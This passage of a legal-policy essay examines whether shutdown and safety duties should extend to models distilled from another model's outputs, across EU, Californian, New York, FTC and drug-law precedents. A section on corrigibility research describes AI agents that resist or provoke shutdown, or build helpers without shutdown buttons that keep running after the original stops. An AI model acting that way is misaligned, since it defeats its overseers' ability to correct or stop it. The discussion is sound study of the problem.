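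The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if those fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office has since sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world, covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Office sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

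*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither case has therefore reached a withdrawal or recall, and neither concerns distillation.

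The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover these incidents, since both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not use Article 93 against an imitator still in testing, even if it had already broken into another company's systems.

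Staffing is another limit. Christoph considers the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An order against a teacher model does not cover models that other companies distilled from it, so the office would need to identify each of those companies, gather evidence and send a separate request.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

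The best-known American attempt at a shutdown duty was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, which it called "covered models", to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. It defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model and of any covered model or covered model derivative "controlled by a developer". Until 2027, a covered model would mainly have been one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

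The bill listed four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- "an unmodified copy of a covered model"
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software

Fine-tuning with more computation than that, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer.

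All four kinds of derivative are copies, so a model trained on another model's answers was not a derivative of that model. In case (b), the imitator would have been a derivative of its base model if the base was large enough, but never of the teacher. In case (c), the new model would have been covered only if its own training qualified it. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have been well below the threshold, although the Commission would presume that it carries systemic risk. In case (a), even a developer's own distilled model could have escaped coverage if the developer had trained it from random weights at low cost.

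The shutdown duty would have covered only models under the developer's control, which would have excluded imitators even if the definition of a derivative had included them. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed the duty after open-source developers objected that they could not stop copies on other people's machines. A developer has no more control over an outsider's imitator than over those copies, so it would not have had to shut the imitator down. The imitator's maker would have had a shutdown duty only if it had developed a covered model itself.

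One provision of SB 1047 could have stopped an imitator regardless of its origin. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The requirement applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, so it would have missed a company doing a small round of fine-tuning. But unlike Article 93, it placed the duty on a company that controlled the machines.

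In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies well to models trained on another model's outputs, since this training can give a cheaper model some of the abilities of an expensive one. A lower compute threshold would have brought more of these models under the bill, but it would not have made the original model's developer responsible for any of them.

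### The laws that replaced it

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, imposes no shutdown duty. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those incidents include the theft of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury, but not the collection of a model's outputs. A developer that trains a model on another model's outputs has its own duties under the law if the training takes more than 10^26 operations. That count includes the training of a base model the developer modifies, but not the training of the model that produced the outputs.

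OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both SB 53 and the AI Act, likewise covers models OpenAI has deployed and some internal uses. Neither law required OpenAI to plan for shutting down another company's model.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm once in use, and it expressly counted some distilled models as frontier models. New York later amended the Act to remove both the ban and the distillation clause. The amended Act relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, much like California's law. Even the original ban applied only to a developer's own deployments, so it would not have made the teacher's developer answerable for an imitator.

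The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would bring back a shutdown duty. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. These would put more continuous pressure on the company than the EU's fines. But the bill applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could distil a dangerous model without being subject to the duty.

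Even a company covered by the bill could carry out an order only on machines it controls, and an imitator runs on someone else's. Shutting down the teacher would stop the imitator's maker from collecting more answers, but the maker could go on training with the answers it had already saved.

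## The view that only the imitator's own maker should owe duties

The company that made an imitator can retrain it, stop serving it or delete it, while the teacher's developer can do none of this. This suggests that the teacher's developer should owe no regulatory or shutdown duties for the imitator, and that the imitator's maker should owe the same duties as the maker of any equally capable model, wherever its training data came from. The AI Act already comes close to this position. This approach is harder to apply when an imitator took little compute to train or regulators can't reach its maker.

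### Control, risk and product law

An imitator's maker picks the base model and the data, decides whether to add safety training, and chooses between selling access and publishing the weights. The teacher's developer sees none of these decisions and may not hear of the imitator until its release. The European Commission's guidelines similarly give a company that heavily modifies a systemic-risk model its own safety duties, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a change will affect the risk. That provider at least made the original weights. A teacher's developer has less information for predicting the risk, since it never had the imitator's weights or influenced its training.

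A critic could answer that the teacher's developer controls who can collect its model's answers before an imitator is trained on them. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, observe that the largest developers do not seem able to stop others from using their models to build competing ones, though they add that developers may lack the incentive. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers are unable to stop this, since by its own count the collection of Claude's answers grew after it complained publicly in February 2026. Even if developers guarded their services better, existing imitators would keep running, so someone else would still have to be responsible for them.

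The argument from risk is that duties should depend on what a model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* traces systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities". If two models give equally good instructions for making a pathogen, regulating one more strictly because Claude wrote part of its training data does not make anyone safer. A rule based on origin would also cover a student's model fine-tuned on harmless answers but miss a dangerous one whose maker had paid human experts to write the data.

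Under product law, likewise, a company that takes apart a rival's heater and sells its own version is responsible for that version. If a design fault forces the rival to recall its heater, the authorities will want to check the copy for the same fault, but they won't expect the rival to recall the copy. EU product law puts the main duties on whoever places a product on the market under its own name. The AI Act defines a provider similarly, and the Commission's guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, its handbook on product law, to explain what placing a model on the market means. A regulator then knows which company to address without tracing where the model's abilities came from.

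Meyers and colleagues support part of this arrangement. They think it can be useful to give one company primary responsibility before release, because that avoids duplicated compliance work. After release, they want every company in the supply chain to share the information that others need to deal with incidents. For distillation, this could mean that a developer who finds a dangerous flaw in a teacher model has to warn the AI Office about companies known to have collected the model's answers, without becoming responsible for the imitator.

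### How the Act reaches a model below the threshold

A new imitator trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and sold in the EU falls just below the compute threshold for being presumed a systemic-risk model. Article 51 of the EU AI Act provides two other grounds for classifying it as one, and neither depends on where the model came from.

Under Article 51(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is automatically classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the imitator performs that well, its maker must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, even if the Commission does not know the model exists.

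The maker could easily overlook these duties, because nobody has defined what counts as a "match". The Commission is supposed to specify benchmarks in delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation), but it had adopted none when it published its guidelines in July 2025. In February 2026, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* cited an internal Commission document that listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the rules de-prioritised for the year.

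The maker may not have to notify the European Commission either. The Commission's *Article 52* applies the two-week notification deadline to any model that meets the high-impact condition. But under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, a maker has to notify it only if the model crosses the compute threshold or if the maker modifies a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider. Neither applies to the imitator, so its maker could owe the full set of safety duties and still have a good defence for never having told the Commission about the model.

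The other route is designation under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4). The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Suppose the imitator is fairly small, writes text and code, operates software tools and has few European customers so far.

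| Criterion | What the Commission would find |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Small, which weighs against designation |
| Quality or size of the data | Many answers from a leading model, which weighs in favour |
| Training compute | 80% of the threshold, which weighs slightly in favour |
| Input and output | Text and code, as with many ordinary models |
| Business and end users | Few, which weighs against |
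| Autonomy and tools | Can carry out tasks with software, which weighs in favour |

Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment without set weights, so the Commission would have wide discretion in a mixed case like this one. The teacher model matters only as evidence that the data were good. The assessment would be the same if the company had bought equally good data from human experts, so designation does not create a duty based on having been trained on another model's outputs.

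The European Commission can start the process itself or act on a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The panel must give its reasons and a point of contact for the provider, who could be difficult to identify if they published the imitator under a pseudonym. The Commission may then request information and test the model.

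If the Commission designates the imitator under Article 52(4), the maker's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The maker must wait at least six months to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must keep a public list of systemic-risk models, so companies building on the imitator could check its status.

Article 52(1) allows a different kind of designation for a model that already had high-impact capabilities when the Commission found out about it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* makes clear that this covers both models whose status was previously unknown and models whose providers failed to notify the Commission. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties of a provider that failed to notify begin when its model meets the condition. The Commission could then try to fine that provider for safety work skipped before the designation, which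 would be much harder after a designation under Article 52(4).

### Designation after release

The Commission's decision to designate an imitator may come too late. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. If the imitator runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can still cut off access after some months of exposure, but if the maker has published the weights, people will already have copies. The compute threshold works much earlier, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. The Commission would struggle to designate a model that early, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research or development.

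The Commission may also hear about problems late. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of models without systemic risk do not have to report serious incidents, even when a product built on the model contributes to someone's death. The company behind the product may have to report the danger under general product rules, but it may know little about how the model was trained.

A free and open-source licence reduces the available information further. For models without systemic risk, it exempts the maker from preparing technical documentation and, if the maker is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The maker loses the exemption if it charges for access or limits the model to research. It also loses the exemption if the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, but the Commission has to build its case for designation without the documents that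 would have helped most. The Commission can still request information from the maker if it can identify the maker.

Lawmakers could deal with much of the delay by requiring the maker of any general-purpose model above some modest level of performance to run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities before release and send the results to the AI Office. The same tests would apply whether or not the model was trained on another model's outputs. Many companies would have to pay for tests of models that turned out to be harmless, so the tests would have to be cheap.

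### Makers the Act may miss

Designation also requires a provider to receive the decision. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a teacher's answers may fall far below the one-third criterion and so not count as a provider. A rule that places duties only on the imitator's maker could then leave no one with those duties.

This objection to the current rules is serious, but a better definition of "provider" would answer it. The Commission could apply its underlying test of significant change directly whenever a small amount of training has a large effect. A collection of expert studies published by the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, includes a framework for classifying modified models as new based on changes in their behaviour. Under such a framework, an open-weight model that had acquired a dangerous ability from 16 million answers could count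 as new, and the company that trained it would be its provider. But companies would have to test their models to find out whether the rules applied, whereas they can usually estimate compute with a short calculation.

Makers outside the EU are harder to regulate. When a company excludes the EU from a release, the Commission can turn to a European business that sells the model in a product, but some uses involve no such business. A criminal could run the imitator on a server outside the EU and use it to attack a hospital in Spain. Nobody would have placed the model on the EU market, so the Commission would have no provider to act against.

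Putting the duty on the teacher's developer would not fill this gap, because the developer could not switch off that server either.

### What the compute threshold misses

If a cheap imitator can be as dangerous as an expensive model, a test based on training compute will miss some dangerous models. Erben and colleagues defend compute as the best measure available before release because developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost. But they also say compute has become a weaker guide to capability, partly because developers now train on data from other models. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any single task, and the danger may lie in a single task, such as designing a pathogen. They estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute after the main run and got a disproportionately large improvement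 in reasoning, though they caution that one model may not be representative.

Meyers and colleagues apply this criticism to distillation. They think a small model derived from a large one above the threshold will probably inherit the large model's risks, even if its own compute falls below the threshold, but they report no experiment that tests this. The Commission's broad definition of a model partly addresses the problem when a developer distils its own model, but not when an outsider distils it. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host other companies' models, were among the project's supporters. Their interests do not obviously explain the paper's conclusions, since it also suggests that hosting platforms could help spread information about incidents.

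Meyers and colleagues propose giving compute a smaller role as the AI Office gains experience in assessing models individually. They also suggest counting users, on the principle that risk grows with the number of people exposed. Counting users makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but works poorly for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where one user may be enough to cause the harm. A developer also cannot count the users of weights that people have downloaded and copied.

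Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which would be more useful against imitators. Suppose an imitator's maker reports using 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it, but it scores as well as models trained with 5 × 10^25, about six times as much. The two usual ways of estimating compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a sixfold gap would stand out, even though inferring compute from test scores is less precise.

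Erben and colleagues intended this check mainly to catch companies that under-report their compute. An imitator's maker might have reported its compute correctly, because the guidelines let it leave out the teacher's training, but the gap would still give the AI Office a reason to test the model and consider designation. The gap would not prove distillation, since better training methods can have the same effect, but a regulator concerned with capability would not need to know the cause.

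### Regulating by capability or by company

A rule based on capability would suit this view best, but the Act measures capability against the most advanced models of the day. The Commission says in its guidelines that this level will change. An imitator that matches a leading model this year may be well behind the leaders next year and fall outside the definition, although it would help someone make a weapon just as well as before. A fixed list of dangerous abilities, with a test for each, would avoid this problem. The Commission can request the withdrawal of a model outside the systemic-risk category, but its maker would have no duty to look for the danger first.

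Some proposals would regulate companies instead of individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for applying rules to the large companies that develop the most powerful models, identified for example by their spending on AI research and development. A regulator would then not have to decide whether a distilled version was a separate model, or how much compute went into it. A company as large as Alibaba could come under such rules for all its models, including any imitators.

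The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was also written with a small group of companies in mind. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, its drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the compute threshold might soon stop serving its purpose. Erben and colleagues would similarly raise the threshold so that it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A higher threshold would save the AI Office from assessing older models that have become ordinary, but it would leave more imitators to be found one at a time.

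Company-based rules have the same weakness, since a small company that published a dangerous imitator could escape any rule based on its size.

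## The view that duties should follow descent from the original model

To stop an imitator under the AI Act, the Commission has to find it, build a case about that particular model and send its maker a separate request. People can keep using it in the meantime. A rule based on descent would shorten the process by extending duties, or even a shutdown order, from the original model to models that other companies trained on its outputs. New York enacted a rule of this kind in December 2025 and removed it three months later.

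### The argument from purpose

A regulator stops a model in order to stop something the model does. Suppose the Commission makes a developer withdraw a model that helps people make pathogens, but three models trained on its outputs give nearly the same help. Anyone who wants that help can still get it, so the public is hardly any safer, even though the developer has lost its product. On this argument, the order should cover those three models as well.

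This argument's premises are about how a model behaves, but its conclusion is about where the model came from. A model trained on the same dangerous answers written by paid human experts would defeat the order just as thoroughly. On its own, the argument supports acting against every model with the dangerous ability, which people who want to regulate by capability already propose. A rule based on descent needs a further reason to single out models trained on the teacher's outputs.

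One possible reason for this view is that descent offers a quick way to predict a model's behaviour. In an invented example, the AI Office can test 20 models a month, and 40% of a withdrawn teacher's imitators share its danger, compared with 5% of other general-purpose models. Testing 20 imitators would find eight dangerous models on average, while testing 20 others would find one. The true rates are unknown and depend on what imitators inherit from their teachers. But even at the invented rates, 12 of the 20 imitators would be harmless, so an order to shut down all of them untested would affect more harmless models than dangerous ones. Descent could justify testing imitators first, but justifying an automatic shutdown would require a much higher rate of danger among them.

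Basing duties on descent can also cover dangerous models that compute thresholds miss. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a Californian policy working group that techniques such as distillation may mean some models below a compute threshold deserve regulation. A descent rule would cover some of those models without lowering the threshold for everyone.

A stronger reason for this view is to prevent evasion. If an order covered only the old weights, a developer that expected one could distil its model into a new one, starting from random weights, and sell the new model under another name. This is a good argument for covering case (a), where a developer distils its own model, and for covering an outside company that works on the developer's behalf. The argument is weak for a rival that collected the model's answers a year earlier for its own purposes, because the rival was not trying to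 escape an order against the developer.

### Successors in research on corrigibility

Research on building AI systems that accept shutdown includes a requirement that resembles a descent rule. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. Among other things, such a system must preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it may create a new agent only if that agent is also corrigible.

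They study shutdown in a simple model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent chooses actions that maximise its expected utility, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes. If the programmers don't press the button, the utility is U_N, their first attempt to describe the task. If they do, the utility is U_S, which in the simplest version is high if the agent's second action is to shut down and lower otherwise.

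If the high number is set too low, the agent has a reason to stop the programmers from pressing the button, and if it is set too high, the agent has a reason to make them press it. In the paper's example, both incentives disappear when the number equals the most the agent could achieve with the button unpressed.

That setting does not stop an agent from building helpers that lack a shutdown button, however. An agent might use its first action to build a helper that speeds up the task. This would raise U_N without lowering U_S, which depends only on whether the first agent shuts down. When the programmers pressed the button, the first agent would stop and the helper would continue. Soares and colleagues therefore add a requirement that the utility function favour building other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands. They knew of no design that met all their requirements.

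Later work has developed the idea. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses "secondary agents" for everything that descends from an agent, including the agents that its creations create. It proposes letting an agent reject updates to itself and all its secondary agents during training, so that it loses nothing by making them corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation, and the limit extends to agents that spawn others. But not every account of the problem requires agents to preserve safety measures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets that requirement aside and concentrates on agents that do not try to prevent shutdown requests.

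Soares and colleagues are concerned with systems that the AI itself builds, so their requirement does not fit well when a customer trains a model to imitate Claude. Claude only answers the customer's questions, while the customer's engineers choose the base model, run the training and decide whether to release the result.

A customer could, however, instruct Claude to write 100,000 training examples, rent computers and fine-tune an open-weight model on the examples. Claude would have carried out most of the steps in building a new agent, so the requirement would apply fairly naturally. But it would not settle whose shutdown commands the new model should obey. The customer can switch its own model off whenever it likes. Keeping the model under the control of the original programmers would mean letting Anthropic shut down a competitor's product.

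The reasoning applies better if the developer is treated as the agent. A developer that builds a replacement with the same dangerous ability, then obeys an order against the original model, has done what the helper-building agent did. This supports a rule against evasion in case (a), but it gives no reason to treat an independent company's model as part of the developer's response to the order.

### New York's distillation clause

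Only one AI safety statute is known to have mentioned training on another model's outputs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to a model of that size, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

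The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The reference to output set the clause apart from California's vetoed SB 1047, which counted only copies of the original model as derivatives.

Under this rule, a model's descent could determine whether it counted as a frontier model. A model trained on a teacher model's outputs using 2 × 10^25 operations could qualify because of its teacher, while a model with identical weights trained without a teacher would have been well below the threshold.

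The $5 million floor was added after the clause was first written. In the version the New York State Senate first printed in March 2025, any model distilled from a frontier model counted as one, even if the training cost a few hundred dollars. The $5 million figure appeared in the definition of a large developer instead. A student's experiment would not have created safety duties, because those fell on large developers and on anyone whose planned training would make them one. But a large developer would have needed a safety protocol for every small distilled model it deployed. Moving the figure into the clause removed that problem. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* omits the floor when it describes the signed law, which makes the clause look broader than it was.

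A large developer had to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model, publish a redacted copy, keep its test results and put appropriate safeguards in place. The state's attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court for an injunction. The Act contained no separate duty to be able to shut a model down, so an injunction against deployment was the closest it came to a withdrawal order.

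The signed Act also gave the teacher's developer some responsibility for imitators, though this is little discussed in commentary on the distillation clause. The safety protocol had to describe how the developer tested whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Distilled models could be frontier models, so this covered the risk of someone training a dangerous imitator. The developer also had to report unauthorised use of its model within 72 hours if the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A campaign with 24,000 fraudulent accounts would seem to be unauthorised use, though the developer could dispute whether it showed such a risk. Both duties concerned the developer's own testing and reporting, and neither required it to stop an imitator.

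### Applying the clause to imitators

Under the Act, compute cost meant the cost of a model's final training run at average US cloud prices. For illustration, if a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second and costs $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The teacher also had to qualify as a frontier model through its own training. The teacher in the earlier EU examples, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been too small, so the comparison below assumes one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Case (b) is the earlier example of an open-weight model fine-tuned on 16 million answers, and case (c) is the new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

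| Condition | Case (b), a fine-tuned base model | Case (c), a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on a larger model's output | Yes | Yes, for the part of the data that came from the teacher |
| Smaller than the teacher | Yes | Depends on the maker's design |
| Similar or equivalent capabilities | Doubtful if it improved mainly at one kind of task | Plausible if it performs close to the teacher overall |
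| Compute cost above $5 million | No, about $21,000 | Yes, about $28 million |
| Maker has spent over $100 million training frontier models | Only if it has other frontier models | Only after about four models of this cost |

The clause would not have covered case (b), which fell far below the cost floor. "Final training run" more naturally means the fine-tuning alone. If a court had also counted the base model's original training, the total would have been about $4 million, still below the floor but close enough that a higher chip price could have changed the result.

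In case (c), the imitator could have been a frontier model while its maker had no duties. The New York State Senate's text placed duties only on a large developer, one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Distilled frontier models counted towards that total, but a company making $28 million imitators would have passed $100 million only with its fourth. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, another law firm's summary, lists spending $5 million on distillation among the criteria for being a large developer, but the bill used that figure only to decide whether a model was a frontier model.

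Other conditions would have been hard to prove. The clause required the teacher to be larger than the imitator, but companies often keep their models' sizes secret. New York would also have needed evidence of the teacher's training compute, which the imitator's maker might not know. The definition limited distillation to supervised learning, so it apparently excluded using a teacher's grades as rewards for reinforcement learning, one of the practices Anthropic accused DeepSeek of. The Act did not specify how much of the training data had to come from the teacher.

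The clause would have worked best on companies that were already large developers. If one of them spent more than $5 million distilling its own frontier model into a cheaper product, the product would have needed the same safeguards as the original. That would have helped prevent evasion, but the clause's purpose, according to Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, was to keep companies like DeepSeek subject to New York's rules. DeepSeek would have owed duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on qualifying models and the models were developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

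### Why New York removed it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to City & State (2025), she had opened the negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53. Lapowsky spoke to two people who had seen the governor's edits and reported that the proposal left out the distillation provisions. One source told her, "They just let China off the hook."

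The original text was due to take effect 90 days after signature, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records its entry into force on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, so the clause was formally in force for eight days.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that defines a frontier model by compute alone. Like SB 53, it does not count the compute used to train a teacher model. The new article also no longer requires testing whether a model could be used to create another, and no longer lists unauthorised use as an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

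The available official explanations are general. In her memo on signing the original Act, Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She also promised that developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting incidents with models that unaffiliated companies had modified. The amendment's ten legislative findings discuss transparency and incident reporting but don't mention distillation. New York probably dropped the clause because California's law had nothing like it, so its removal is weak evidence that the state considered and rejected duties based on descent.

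### Deleting models made from wrongly obtained data

US consumer-protection law offers a more established example of acting against a model because of what it was built from. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of the photo app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about the app's use of face recognition and about whether it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information collected from the app's users.

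The FTC had taken a similar approach in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that gathered data through a Facebook app. That order covered work product derived even partly from the data, "including any algorithms or equations", according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner at the time of the Everalbum settlement, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted by the World Privacy Forum.

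These orders place the burden on the company that holds the derived model, so they are relevant to whether an imitator's maker should owe duties because of the model's origin. They also apply however little the data contributed to the model. If an order against an imitator used the same wording about a teacher's outputs, it would cover both a base model fine-tuned on those outputs and a new model that drew 1% of its training data from them.

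But an order to delete a model because its teacher was withdrawn as dangerous would have a different basis. Everalbum had to delete its models because of how it had obtained and used people's photos, and that order would have applied even if the models were harmless. Withdrawing a dangerous teacher does not mean that its past answers were wrongly obtained. If a company had paid for every answer, the reasoning in the Everalbum case would not require it to delete the model it trained on them, even if that model were dangerous.

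Even where an outsider used false accounts, the legal wrong is less clear than in Everalbum's case. LawAI considers a trade secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current law and warns against treating every breach of a website's terms as theft. The FTC could try to argue deception instead, but its orders about photos do not show that a court would accept that argument for a model's answers.

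The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, comes closer to a safety recall. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, leading staff to follow or accuse innocent customers. Under the settlement, Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell third parties that had received the material to delete it too.

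The FTC therefore ordered deletion partly because of how a system had harmed people, and the settlement covered some material Rite Aid didn't hold. For that material, though, Rite Aid had to send instructions to the recipients but gained no power over them. A teacher model's developer could similarly notify companies it knew had collected the model's answers, but a company that had used false accounts to collect them would have little reason to comply. Everalbum and Rite Aid also both agreed to settle, so neither order is a court ruling that the FTC could impose the same remedy on an unwilling company.

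### Withdrawing generic drugs with the original

US drug law has a rule much closer to an automatic shutdown. A company that wants to sell a generic version of an approved drug can file a shortened application without repeating the original's clinical trials. It has to show that its product has the same active ingredient and is bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs it at about the same rate and extent. Under section 355(j)(6) of title 21 of the US Code, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdraws the original's approval on safety grounds, it must withdraw or suspend the generic's approval too. The FDA must do the same if the maker stops selling the original and the agency determines that safety or effectiveness was the reason.

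If the rule were applied to AI, an order against a model would also remove models trained on its outputs from the market, without proof that each one was dangerous. As with the FTC's orders, the company behind the derived product would bear the burden.

A generic drug loses its approval automatically because its maker asked the FDA to accept the original's evidence of safety, and that evidence has failed. The drug rule depends more on this reliance than on the two drugs' shared chemistry. A company that had run its own full set of trials on the same molecule could hold an independent approval. Section 355(j)(6) would not remove that approval, so the FDA would have to bring a separate case.

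A developer that trains a new model on the original model's outputs usually does not ask a regulator to accept the original model's safety tests as proof that the new one is safe. Under the AI Act, it also has no prior approval that the Commission could withdraw.

Another difficulty is showing that two models are equivalent. In the usual test of bioequivalence, the confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs' absorption has to fall between 80% and 125%. There is no accepted equivalence test for models. Two models could score within a few points of each other on ordinary benchmarks while only one could help design a pathogen, and the imitator's maker might have removed the dangerous ability or added a new one. The FDA can usually infer that drugs with the same molecule carry the same dangers, but a regulator cannot infer this about two models because they give similar answers to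 everyday questions.

The drug rule also works because generic makers benefit from disclosing their products' origin. By naming the original drug in their applications, they avoid the cost of repeating its trials. A descent rule for AI would give an imitator's maker only a reason to conceal the teacher model, since disclosing it would expose the imitator to a shutdown order that an identical model of undeclared origin would escape. Concealment would be even easier for imitators trained on other imitators.

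Lawmakers could apply the drug rule only to makers who choose to rely on a teacher's safety file. A maker that declared its teacher and showed that its own model behaved similarly on a set of dangerous tasks could skip some of the required testing. If the regulator later withdrew the teacher for a danger the tests had missed, the imitator would lose its exemption and have to leave the market until its maker had tested it independently. The teacher's developer would probably have to agree before competitors could use its safety file. As in drug law, the regulator would have to establish why the teacher had left the market, because developers often retire old models to save money.

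### Holding the original drug maker liable

A separate line of drug cases concerns whether the original company should be liable for harm from another company's product. In *Conte v. Wyeth* (2008), a California appeal court let a patient who had taken only generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, sue the maker of the branded version over its warnings. The state's Supreme Court took the same approach in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), which concerned twins allegedly harmed by a generic asthma drug that their mother took to delay early labour. Novartis had sold its rights to the branded drug about six years before she took the generic, but the court allowed a claim that the company had failed to update the warnings while it still controlled them.

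The California courts relied on the federal requirement that a generic drug carry the same warnings as the original, which means the original's maker effectively writes the label for both. That maker can foresee that doctors will rely on its label when they prescribe the generic. The generic's maker cannot strengthen the warnings on its own, and the US Supreme Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients therefore cannot sue it under state law for failing to do so. Without a claim against the original's maker, a patient who took the generic may have nobody to sue over the warning.

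Most American courts that have considered this kind of liability have rejected it. They generally hold that a company is liable for the products it makes or sells and should not have to pay for injuries from a competitor's product. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts took a middle position in 2018 and allowed claims only where the maker of the original product had acted recklessly.

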